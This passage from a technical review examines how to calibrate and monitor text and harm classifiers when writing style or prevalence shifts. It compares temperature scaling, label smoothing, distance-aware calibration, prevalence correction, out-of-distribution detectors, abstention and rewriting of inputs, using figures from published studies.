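For RoBERTa, Desai and Durrett's best temperature was 1.39 on Quora questions and 2.79 on tweets. With two labels, a confidence of 0.99 means a logit gap of 4.6. Dividing that gap by 1.39 gives 3.3, or a confidence of 0.96, while dividing it by 2.79 gives 1.65, or a confidence of 0.84. If the Quora temperature were used on tweets, the expected error rate for such predictions would therefore be about one in 28, when the better estimate is about one in six.

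In their main test, Desai and Durrett used the temperature from the familiar data on the new data. They did this for the three changes described earlier: from Quora to Twitter, from one collection of sentence pairs to a more varied one, and from ordinary to deliberately difficult continuations.

| Change | Model | T, familiar data | T, new data | ECE on new data, uncorrected | ECE on new data, familiar T |
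|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora to Twitter | BERT | 1.34 | 2.91 | 0.085 | 0.072 |
| Quora to Twitter | RoBERTa | 1.39 | 2.79 | 0.096 | 0.079 |
| Sentence pairs | BERT | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| Sentence pairs | RoBERTa | 1.16 | 1.25 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Continuations | BERT | 0.99 | 3.61 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| Continuations | RoBERTa | 1.10 | 2.77 | 0.119 | 0.112 |

The temperature fitted to the familiar data worked well on the new sentence pairs, which needed nearly the same one. It cut RoBERTa's ECE on Quora from 0.023 to 0.009 but did little on Twitter. Some of the extra softening that the tweets needed may be due to their different definition of a paraphrase. Desai and Durrett don't report the ECE with the Twitter temperature. BERT's ECE on the ordinary continuations fell from 0.025 to 0.009 after scaling, yet dividing by its temperature of 0.99 changes hardly anything, so the temperatures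 and the ECE figures may come from different runs.

Kong and colleagues object that a single temperature is too inflexible to correct all of a classifier's logits. For the invented classifier from the first section, this seems to matter less than fitting the temperature on the right texts. If that classifier had only two labels, a temperature of about 1.1 would correct its scores on headlines but reduce its ECE on posts only from 0.106 to 0.094. A temperature of 2 would reduce it to 0.01. The small remaining error arises because one temperature doesn't fit every score perfectly. For example, it turns a confidence of 0.70 into 0.60 where the accuracy is 0.65.

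### Training for less certainty

Label smoothing acts earlier, by changing the targets during fine-tuning. The correct label gets a target of 1 − α instead of 1, and the other labels share α equally. With three labels and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The gradient for each logit is still the predicted probability minus the target, but it now reaches zero when the correct label has a probability of 0.9. With two labels, that is a logit gap of 2.2, so training no longer pushes the gap to 5 or 10 on texts that the classifier already gets right.

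In Desai and Durrett's 2020 tests, smoothing made calibration worse on all the familiar data and usually better on the new data. RoBERTa's ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.061 on the familiar Quora data. On new data, it fell from 0.096 to 0.089 on Twitter and from 0.119 to 0.021 on the difficult continuations, but rose from 0.036 to 0.045 on the more varied sentence pairs. The worse calibration on familiar data makes sense, because a classifier that is right 98% of the time on easy questions becomes underconfident if training holds its confidence near 0.9.

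Smoothing and temperature scaling together lowered RoBERTa's ECE on Twitter to 0.053, the lowest of the four combinations, but raised it to 0.087 on Quora. The rise is surprising because the temperature was fitted on Quora data. However, fitting minimises cross-entropy loss, and ECE can rise even when that loss falls.

Kong and colleagues found no such trade-off in the same year. In their tests, smoothing improved BERT's calibration on familiar text, for example lowering its ECE from 0.116 to 0.062 on 20 Newsgroups. The two results are compatible if smoothing lowers confidence whether or not that confidence is too high. Before smoothing, Kong and colleagues' BERT was badly overconfident, while Desai and Durrett's was nearly calibrated. Smoothing should therefore worsen calibration on familiar text only if the classifier is already well calibrated there.

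Kong and colleagues' method adds two terms to the usual loss. Both use artificial training examples, which the method creates by slightly shifting a text's input vectors (the numbers that represent its tokens).

- For the first term, it picks another text from the same batch and moves the original slightly, so that BERT's features for it become more like those of the other text. The target becomes 90% the original label and 10% the other text's label. This teaches the network to change its probabilities gradually between examples.
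- For the second term, it moves the original ten times as far, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The result is meant to lie outside the range of real texts, and the term penalises any confident answer to it.

On 20 Newsgroups, the method reduced BERT's ECE from 0.116 to 0.044, and accuracy stayed at 84.5%. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to 0.082. The second term mattered most for unfamiliar inputs. When film reviews were mixed in with the newsgroup posts, the score for detecting them by low confidence was 0.22 for ordinary BERT, 0.44 with only the first term and 0.64 with both. The score for detecting BERT's errors rose less, from 0.03 to 0.11.

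The unfamiliar texts in these tests had topics outside the classifier's labels, so none of the tests involved a change of style. Kong and colleagues found that ECE rose sharply if the second term's examples lay too close to real texts, because the classifier then became underconfident. If posts in a new register lie about as far from the training texts as the artificial examples do, the method could make the classifier underconfident on posts it would classify correctly.

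### Corrections that depend on the text

Since the right temperature differs between registers, several methods try to predict the correction from the new texts themselves.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification*, adjust the temperature to a whole batch of new text. They measure the shift between a clean data set and a noisy one, using the classifier's uncertainty and the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average features of the two sets. The size of the shift determines the temperature. They tested the method with four kinds of noise at five strengths, on tasks that included classifying news topics and emotions. ECE was about 46% lower than with ensemble temperature scaling, which blends the softened probabilities with the original ones and an even split across the classes. The noise consisted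 of errors such as swapped characters, so the result covers misspelt headlines but not headlines rewritten as posts.

*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs labelled data from several known settings. The method fits a separate temperature for each setting, then uses linear regression to predict that temperature from the features in the network's second-to-last layer. The same formula gives each new input its own temperature, even if its setting is unknown. Yu, Bates and colleagues fitted the method on microscope images of cells from four experiments and tested it on images from fourteen others. For one network, ECE on the new experiments was 0.138 with a single temperature and 0.053 with predicted ones. On some individual settings, the method did slightly worse than ordinary scaling.

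Yu and colleagues used only image data sets, so the method's value for text is unknown. A harm detector would need labelled posts, comments and headlines before the method could predict a temperature for forum threads. Their theory predicts good results only if the new setting resembles a mixture of the known ones. A linear formula could also give a very unusual text a temperature near or below zero, and a negative temperature would reverse the order of the labels.

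Distance-aware calibration has the best evidence on a change of register. Gasparin and Detommaso (2024), in *Distance-aware Calibration for Pre-trained Language Models*, measure the distance d between a new text's vector and its nearest neighbours among the training texts. They then mix the classifier's probabilities with an even split over the K labels:

$$p'_k = e^{-\varphi d}\,p_k + \left(1 - e^{-\varphi d}\right)\frac{1}{K}$$

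A text at distance zero keeps its probabilities, and one very far away gets a probability of 1/K for every label. With two labels, a confidence of 0.97 becomes 0.93 when φd is 0.1 and 0.79 when it is 0.5. The formula can't change the predicted label, because it multiplies all the probabilities by the same positive number and adds the same amount to each. It can, however, change which texts rank as most certain, which a single temperature can't do when there are two labels.

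To choose φ, Gasparin and Detommaso need up to 1,000 labelled texts from the training register and 1,000 unlabelled texts from some other source. They look for a value that separates the two sets by confidence without worsening ECE on the labelled set. The unlabelled texts don't have to come from the register where the classifier will be used, which is an advantage over Zhang and colleagues' method.

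When RoBERTa was trained on Quora and tested on Twitter, its ECE was 0.124 uncorrected, 0.087 with temperature scaling and 0.044 with distance-aware calibration. BERT's was 0.113, 0.075 and 0.038. On the more varied sentence pairs, distance-aware calibration gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling with BERT (0.028 against 0.062) but a higher one with RoBERTa (0.066 against 0.045). The Twitter result is encouraging, but Quora and Twitter define a paraphrase differently, which affects this result as much as it did Desai and Durrett's.

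The method assumes that a classifier should be less confident on unfamiliar text. As the argument about background features showed, that assumption is wrong when only the style has changed and the cues to the label are intact. In that case the formula would make a calibrated classifier underconfident. The formula also can't raise confidence, and it requires access to the training texts, which a team that buys a classifier may not have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a survey of models that return quick decisions instead of generated text, still lists calibration under distribution shift among the open challenges.

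### Changes in how common harm is

A harm detector's scores can also go wrong because harm is rarer on the new platform than in the training data. This calls for a different correction. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text with score s is harmful are the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid s)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid s)} = \frac{p(s\mid \text{harmful})}{p(s\mid \text{harmless})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

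Here π is the share of harmful texts. If the first ratio stays the same and the share changes from π to π′, only the last factor changes. Taking logarithms gives the correction for a calibrated score p:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose the classifier was trained on balanced data and is used on a platform where 1% of posts are harmful. A score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one. Multiplying by 1/99, the odds that a post on the platform is harmful, gives odds of 0.091, or a probability of 0.08.

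The correction for prevalence moves every logit gap by the same amount, here 4.6, while a temperature divides every gap by the same number. They have quite different effects on the score for "harmful":

| Original score | After a temperature of 2.79 | After correction to 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

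The prevalence correction changes labels, since a post originally scored 0.9 now counts as harmless. A platform that wants to delete only posts with at least a 0.9 chance of being harmful would need a threshold of 0.999 on the original scale.

The formula fails if the style changes as well. In the earlier example of false alarms, a harmful post was 160 times as likely as a harmless one to score above the threshold in the training style, but only 17 times as likely in the new style. A team that knew 1% of the new posts were harmful but kept the old ratio would expect 62% of its deletions to be right, when only 14% were.

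A team can tell the two changes apart by labeling some posts from the new platform and comparing their scores with those in the old test set, separately for harmful and harmless posts. If the score distributions match for both groups and only the proportions of harmful and harmless posts differ, the log-odds correction is enough. A rise in the scores of harmless posts, as in the example, points to a change in the texts or in what the labels mean.

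### What stayed stable in the Perspective scores

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, tested such assumptions on the Perspective API, the toxicity-scoring service, to estimate how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. They took equal numbers of comments about each story from the three platforms, so that no platform's sample had more comments about a controversial story than the others. For each platform, they had five crowdworkers label each of about 1,150 comments from August 2021, then fitted a curve that converts a Perspective score into the probability of a toxic label.

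All the curves lay below the diagonal, so the scores were too high throughout. The workers judged fewer than half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.5 to be toxic. The curves also differed by platform, and a comment with that score was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two platforms. Since the comments were about the same stories, this difference probably reflects how people write on each platform.

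Wu and Resnick then estimated toxicity for every week of 2022 without new labels, trying two assumptions about what had stayed the same since August 2021. The first is that the curve stays the same, so a comment with a given score is as likely to be toxic as before. The second is that toxic and harmless comments each keep the same distribution of scores. The log-odds correction relies on the second assumption.

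In May 2022, Perspective changed and began to give many comments much lower scores, which happened to allow a comparison of the two assumptions. Wu and Resnick fitted separate curves for the old and new versions on the same labelled comments. Estimates that assumed stable score distributions still dropped sharply at the changeover, although the toxicity of the comments is unlikely to have changed that week. Estimates that assumed a stable curve moved only slightly. The choice of assumption also determined whether Twitter came out as more or less toxic than Reddit towards the end of 2022.

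This favours the stable curve for weekly changes within one platform, but it doesn't make it safe to use one platform's curve on another. Wu and Resnick point out that the mix of texts receiving a given score can change even if every text keeps its correct label. In the hypothetical harm classifier described earlier, a threat and a report of a killing could both score 0.88 because of a violent verb. Most posts with that score would be threats, while most headlines with it would be reports, so the curve would change with the register.

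A wrong assumption causes less error when the classifier is more accurate. In one of Wu and Resnick's simulations, the wrong assumption gave an estimate of 98% positive with a weak classifier, when the true share was 33%. With a strong classifier, the estimate was 63% and the true share was 60%. Classifiers tend to become weaker on a new register, which is where a team has to rely on such assumptions.

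### How many labels a correction needs

None of these studies establishes how few labelled texts are enough. Wu and Resnick used about 1,150 comments per platform, or 5,750 individual judgements, and their intervals for sampling error were fairly narrow, but they didn't try smaller samples.

If 85% of the predictions in some range of scores are right, a rough sampling calculation shows that about 200 labels from that range are enough to estimate this percentage to within 5 points, and about 1,200 to within 2. Fewer labels are needed to detect that a correction is much too weak. Among 100 tweets with an original confidence of 0.99, the expected number of errors is about four under the Quora temperature and about 16 under the Twitter temperature, so a sample of that size would usually be enough to tell them apart.

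These counts refer to posts in the relevant score range, which may be rare. If 1% of posts score above 0.9, a random sample would need about 20,000 posts to include 200 of them. Wu and Resnick avoid this by choosing comments according to their scores and labelling more from the rare ranges. They still choose randomly within each range, so the sample gives the right curve. But the sample as a whole has the wrong share of toxic comments, so a team must combine the curve with the scores of all posts to work out the prevalence.

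### When to retrain instead

Labels from the new register are enough to make the confidence scores match the classifier's accuracy on average, but decisions based on those scores may still be bad. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) divides the avoidable loss from a classifier's decisions into a part that recalibration can remove and a part that remains.

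The first part depends on the threshold. Suppose deleting a harmless post is nine times as bad as publishing a harmful one, so the best rule is to delete posts with at least a 0.9 chance of being harmful. If posts scored 0.99 are harmful only 84% of the time, the platform deletes them when it should publish them. If publishing a harmful post counts as a loss of 1, deleting one of these posts has an expected loss of 0.16 × 9, or 1.44, compared with 0.84 for publishing it. The overconfidence therefore adds 0.6 to the expected loss per post. If both errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5, and the platform would delete these posts with or without the overconfidence, so the expected loss would not change.

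The second part arises when texts with the same score have different chances of being harmful. Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure this by the grouping loss, the variance of the true probability f\* among texts with the same score:

$$\text{GL}(s) = \text{Var}\left[f^*(X) \mid f(X) = s\right]$$

On the forum described in the section on missed harm, the classifier gave all 855 posts without an insult or similar cue a score of about 0.01 for "harmful", although 266 of them were hateful. Recalibration would raise the score of all 855 posts to 0.31, which matches the share that were hateful, but at a threshold of 0.5 the platform would still publish all 266 hateful posts.

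For a recalibrated score c below the threshold t, Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the remaining avoidable cost per post is at least

$$U\,\bigl[\text{GL} - c\,(t - c)\bigr]$$

whenever the bracket is positive, where U is the sum of the costs of the two errors. If a careful reader could tell every hateful post from every harmless one, the grouping loss on the forum would be 0.31 × 0.69, or 0.214. With a cost of 1 for each error, the minimum is 2 × (0.214 − 0.059), or 0.31 per post, which is exactly the share of these posts that the platform wrongly publishes. Removing that cost requires a classifier that can tell polite slander from a question about a bike.

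Perez-Lebel and colleagues tried this on six pretrained models and 14 hate-speech data sets, with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Their estimate of the first part explained 88% of the variation in the gains from recalibration. ECE predicted those gains very poorly because it does not depend on the threshold. Their estimate of the second part explained about half of the variation in the gains from further training beyond those from recalibration, while ECE and the usual performance measures explained at most a tenth.

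They found no recalibration method better than isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. More elaborate methods took at least ten times as long and gained less. A team can therefore start with isotonic regression, estimate the remaining grouping loss, and retrain only if that loss is large near its threshold. Poor ranking is also a reason to retrain. On HateXplain, Surana's toxicity classifier ranked a harmful post above a harmless one only 56% of the time, so a good recalibration would move almost every score close to the overall share of harmful posts.

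Perez-Lebel and colleagues also propose a less demanding step between the two. It divides the texts into regions according to the network's features, then replaces each score with the share of harmful texts among those in the same region with similar scores. If headlines and posts fell into different regions, a violent verb could count for less in a headline. The method improved results less than retraining did, and using too many regions would leave too few labelled texts in each. The data sets differ in more than style, and "fine-tuning" in these experiments means retraining only the last layer, so the results don't show how much a team would gain by retraining the whole network on a new register.

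## Detecting a change of style, abstaining and rewriting

A team can collect labels from a new register only if it notices that the register has changed. The classifier's own confidence might raise the alarm by dropping on unfamiliar text. Another candidate is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The language model learns from the same texts as the classifier, but without their labels. For a text of T tokens,

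$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If half the tokens are instead hashtags and slang, each with a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity rises to 100.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compared the two detectors in 2021. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa as the classifier and GPT-2, a generative model of about the same size, as the language model. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text has a higher perplexity, or a lower confidence, than a randomly chosen familiar one. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and Yelp contains business reviews.

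| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Accuracy, familiar text | Accuracy, new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.987 | 0.575 | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.979 | 0.662 | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.779 | 0.671 | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.969 | 0.826 | 95.5% | 89.2% |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.866 | 0.618 | 98.2% | 93.2% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 | 98.2% | 88.9% |

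Perplexity was the better detector on all six pairs. This fits the paper's derivation, in which an ideal classifier's confidence depends on cues to the label and not on style. For example, the word "best" is as positive about a restaurant as about a film. Confidence was the better detector when the topics changed instead. On news stories about 36 topics absent from the training data, it scored 0.789 and perplexity scored 0.602.

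### A detected change is not a detected error

High perplexity is not a reliable sign that a classifier has made a mistake. In the first row of the table, perplexity separated Yelp reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, yet the classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp. If a team manually checked every text above a perplexity threshold that catches 95% of Yelp reviews, it would read 950 of every 1,000 Yelp reviews. It would find about 53 errors, assuming the flagged reviews are no harder to classify than the rest, compared with about 59 in 950 random film reviews.

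In the last row, perplexity gave nearly the same AUROC, but accuracy fell by 9.3 points. The team couldn't have determined from perplexity alone which of the two situations it was in.

Confidence did better at this, although it is the weaker detector of style. The paper also reports results on six pairs of collections for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Over all twelve pairs, the AUROC of confidence was above 0.75 in the five where accuracy fell by more than six points, and below 0.68 in the other seven. However, the twelve pairs come from only six collections, and the pattern doesn't always hold. On the scrambled newsgroup posts described earlier, the same drop in average confidence went with a very different accuracy.

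Recent papers also separate detecting unfamiliar inputs from detecting misclassified ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that scores based on distances between feature vectors are aimed more at the first task, and that elaborate scores rarely beat simple confidence at the second. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that detectors built on a trained classifier have irreducible errors because the problem is misspecified. A classifier learns to separate its labels, and it can do that without encoding where a text came from.

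### Newer detectors

A spammer could evade a detector based on perplexity by repeating a phrase, because a language model predicts repeated phrases easily. When the researchers added "and true is true" five times to familiar sentence pairs, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196, far worse than guessing. It also failed to detect spelling errors, with an AUROC of 0.439.

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares the probability of a text under the fine-tuned language model with its probability under the original one. This should help with repetition, since both models give a repeated phrase a high probability and its effect largely cancels out. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) drops fine-tuning and measures how far a text's vector in a pretrained model lies from those of the training texts. With the threshold set to catch 95% of one class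 of text, this method made no false detections in most of the paper's tests.

In 2025 Abbas and colleagues trained a detector using unfamiliar text written by a language model. The detector was a Llama-2 classifier with a third label, "unfamiliar", alongside toxic and harmless. It distinguished Civil Comments from ToxiGen with an AUROC of 0.966, while ordinary confidence scored 0.658. At the threshold that passes 95% of familiar comments, the detector passed 13% of the ToxiGen statements, compared with 93% for confidence. For film reviews from SST-2, AUROC rose from 0.543 with confidence to 0.977 with the detector.

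The third label lowered accuracy on familiar comments from 92.0% to 89.3% in the ToxiGen test. Keeping the classifier unchanged and adding a separate detector avoids that loss, and it worked about as well in a comparison by Abbas and colleagues. But they trained a new version for each unfamiliar collection, so a team would have to guess roughly what the new text will be like.

Tests from 2026 confirm that confidence is a weak detector of unfamiliar text, though they did not specifically test changes of style. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) used AG News as the familiar text and four other collections as the unfamiliar text. Its method beat confidence on all four, but methods based on similarity to the training texts did best. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes another detector, states that detection methods designed for natural language are still underexplored.

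### Abstaining on doubtful answers

A classifier that abstains answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of inputs it answers. It also lowers the error rate among those answers if confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A risk-coverage curve plots this error rate against coverage. The invented topic classifier from the first section has an error rate of 6.8% on headlines when it answers all of them and 4% when it answers only the 90% it is most confident about. On posts, its error rate falls from 19% to 15% when it answers only the 80% it is most confident about.

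Zheng and colleagues drew such curves for the small Qwen model that lists names in filings, news and tweets. They scored each sentence by the model's lowest confidence in any name it listed, and counted the sentence as wrong if the model made any mistake, including missing a name. On filings, 34.3% of sentences were wrong. Among the 40% with the highest scores, fewer than 2% were wrong, or at most two of about 120 sentences.

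On financial news, abstention reduced the error rate from 58.8% to between 15% and 25% at low coverage. That is still about ten times the 2% that the results on filings would have led a team to expect.

On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and none of the confidence scores could be used to select a usefully large set of error-free sentences. The area under the risk-coverage curve (the average error rate over all levels of coverage) was between 0.92 and 0.95.

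This failure is weaker evidence about harm detectors than it seems. A harm detector with two labels that was wrong on 95% of posts could be fixed by swapping the labels. Here, the tweets contained about two names each, and the model found 24% of all names. If it finds each name independently, it finds both in only about 6% of tweets. Missed names, which have no confidence score, could therefore account for nearly the whole error rate by themselves. Among the names the model did list, keeping the most confident 60% raised precision from 31% to 43% on tweets, as large a gain as on news.

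Abstention can also fail when almost every score is extreme. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained detectors of machine-written text on nine kinds of writing and tested them on a tenth, leaving out each of the ten kinds in turn. Of the 10,000 test texts, 99.4% received a probability of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. A team that reviewed the remaining 60 or so texts could correct at most that many errors.

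When general-purpose models are used as moderators, the benefit of abstaining depends on the model. In Hu's tests, answering only the half of the texts on which the model was more confident cut Qwen2.5-32B's error rate from 13.6% to 4.4%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 46.4% to 33.2%. Choosing the more confident half separately within each data set still cut Qwen's error rate to 4.9%, so its gain didn't come from favouring the easier sets.

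A team can also have the classifier abstain on texts that look unfamiliar, instead of those it classifies with low confidence. Abbas and colleagues mixed Civil Comments with ToxiGen and let a classifier answer 80% of the mixture. Their detector removed 60% of the ToxiGen statements, compared with 34% for an existing score called DICE, and the error rate on the remaining texts was lower. The same rule would mostly have discarded correct answers on the Yelp reviews above.

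### Rewriting the text instead

Another option leaves the classifier alone and changes its input. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in 2024, using Stable Beluga 2 as the language model:

1. They gave the language model 16 texts from the training register and asked it to paraphrase the new text as if it were one of them.
2. They collected four rewrites of each text.
3. BERT classified the original and the four rewrites.
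4. They averaged the five sets of probabilities and took the label with the highest average.

Suppose BERT gives the Yahoo! post 0.97 for Sci/Tech and 0.02 for Business, but gives each rewrite 0.18 and 0.80. The averages are 0.34 and 0.64, so the label changes to Business. The confidence also falls from 0.97 to 0.64, which is reasonable when the versions disagree. O'Brien and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so it is still an open question whether averaging makes the scores more trustworthy in general.

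They also tried plain paraphrasing, without examples of the training register, and using the language model as the classifier.

| Texts | BERT alone | Rewriting in the training register | Plain paraphrasing | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original style | 94.43% | 93.53% | 93.72% | 81.39% |
| News as posts | 88.57% | 89.72% | 88.97% | 80.50% |
| Civil Comments | 88.46% | 91.45% | 90.58% | 76.32% |
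| Other toxicity sets, average | 53.88% | 61.06% | 64.67% | 71.76% |

Rewriting the posts recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that BERT had lost to the change of style. It corrected a net 88 of the 7,600 posts, but rewriting the same stories in their original style added 68 errors. Rewriting every text would therefore improve overall accuracy only if posts made up more than about 44% of the texts.

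The gain on toxicity looks much larger, but as noted earlier, rewriting in the training register helped only on harmless texts, so some of the gain may come from BERT answering "harmless" more often. On the mostly toxic AdvCivil set, BERT scored 52% with rewriting and 63% with plain paraphrasing, probably because paraphrasing removes the deliberate typos. That difference accounts for nearly all of paraphrasing's lead on the three sets. Rewriting that helps only on harmless texts is a poor choice for a platform worried about missed abuse.

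Translating the texts into German and back, a simpler technique, raised BERT's average on the three toxicity sets to 62.11%, more than rewriting them in the training register did. Inserting or swapping individual words lowered the average slightly.

The rewrites probably don't work by restoring the training register. When O'Brien and colleagues rewrote film reviews to resemble Amazon reviews, the similarity between the average vectors of the two collections, where 1 means the same direction, rose only from 0.329 to 0.345. Still, rewriting with examples beat plain paraphrasing on sentiment, 57.17% to 55.24%, so the examples seem to help.

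Rewriting can also introduce new mistakes. For texts with negative sentiment, it caused slightly more errors than it corrected. The prompt allowed the language model to "change the details" if necessary, which is harmless for a story about web hosting but risky for a post whose meaning depends on which group it names.

The method needs four generated rewrites and five classifications for every input. Accuracy largely levelled off after two rewrites, so a team could generate two instead of four. The uncertainty gate described earlier saves more computation, but it let through most of BERT's errors on the rewritten news.

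On unfamiliar toxic text, asking the language model directly took less computation and was more accurate than rewriting. On news, BERT did better than the language model, with or without rewriting. Asking the model directly has probably become a stronger option since 2024, as the recent models that Wang and Song prompted did very well on HateCheck, though that is a different test. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (2026) reports that averaging predictions over altered inputs has brought smaller gains in text classification than in vision, where the technique is well established.

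A team that controls the classifier's weights can instead adapt it to the new text while it is in use. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tries this on detectors of machine-written text, together with a different training method. An ordinary detector trained on Reddit posts recognised only 12% of human-written reviews as human, and the adapted one recognised 66%. When the detectors were trained on reviews and tested on Reddit posts, the figure rose only from 11% to 13%. The benefit evidently depends heavily on the direction of the change, and a team would need labels to find out how much it gains.

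### A staged design

No single step handles both unfamiliar writing and confident errors, but a team could combine them:

1. Screen the register. If the texts come from a new source or look unlike the training texts, hold them back from automatic decisions.
2. Label a random sample from each new register and check the classifier's accuracy and confidence on it.
3. Where the classifier still works, let it decide the texts above a confidence threshold fitted to that sample.
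4. Send everything else to reviewers, and use their labels to recalibrate or retrain.

Zheng and colleagues propose a shorter version, which sends texts from a severely different register straight to human review. The second step is an addition based on the Yelp result, in which a screen alone would have stopped a classifier that was working well.

Detecting a change of style is often easy. A platform usually knows where its texts come from, and if it doesn't, it can compare batches instead of single texts. If the logarithm of perplexity is half a standard deviation higher in the new register, it separates single posts with an AUROC of only about 0.64, but averages over 100 posts from each register differ by five times the standard error of one average. If the team already has samples of both registers, a simple word-counting model may be enough. In the 2021 study, such a model separated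 every pair of review collections with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

At a threshold of 0.9, the invented topic classifier labels 800 of 1,000 posts and gets 120 of them wrong. Holding back all 800 for review would prevent about one error for every seven posts read. If the classifier were 96% accurate on those posts, as it is on headlines, reviewers would have to read 25 posts to prevent one error, and the team might prefer to let the classifier label them.

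After the second step, one can try rewriting texts in a register where accuracy has dropped. The labelled sample can show whether rewriting helps on harmful and harmless texts separately, and whether a current language model would do better on its own.

Most of the evidence for this design comes from tests of one step at a time. Zheng and colleagues tested abstention but did not build or test the screen that would come before it. O'Brien and colleagues combined rewriting with a gate based on uncertainty, but not with a screen or human review. Abbas and colleagues came closest to joining the first and third steps, since their detector selects which texts a classifier should answer, but their rule uses no separate confidence threshold. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) addresses the third and fourth steps with a method meant to keep the error rate among answered texts below a set limit as the text keeps changing,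 and to update the model only if this improves accuracy on the new text without lowering it on the old.

Steps that work separately may not work in sequence. A screen changes the mix of texts that reach the classifier, so a threshold fitted before the screen was added may be wrong afterwards. The steps can also miss the same posts. A politely worded slander from the platform that supplied the training data may have ordinary perplexity, and the classifier may label it "harmless" with a confidence of 0.98, so it would pass both checks. The team would find such posts only by having people read a random sample of what the system had accepted.
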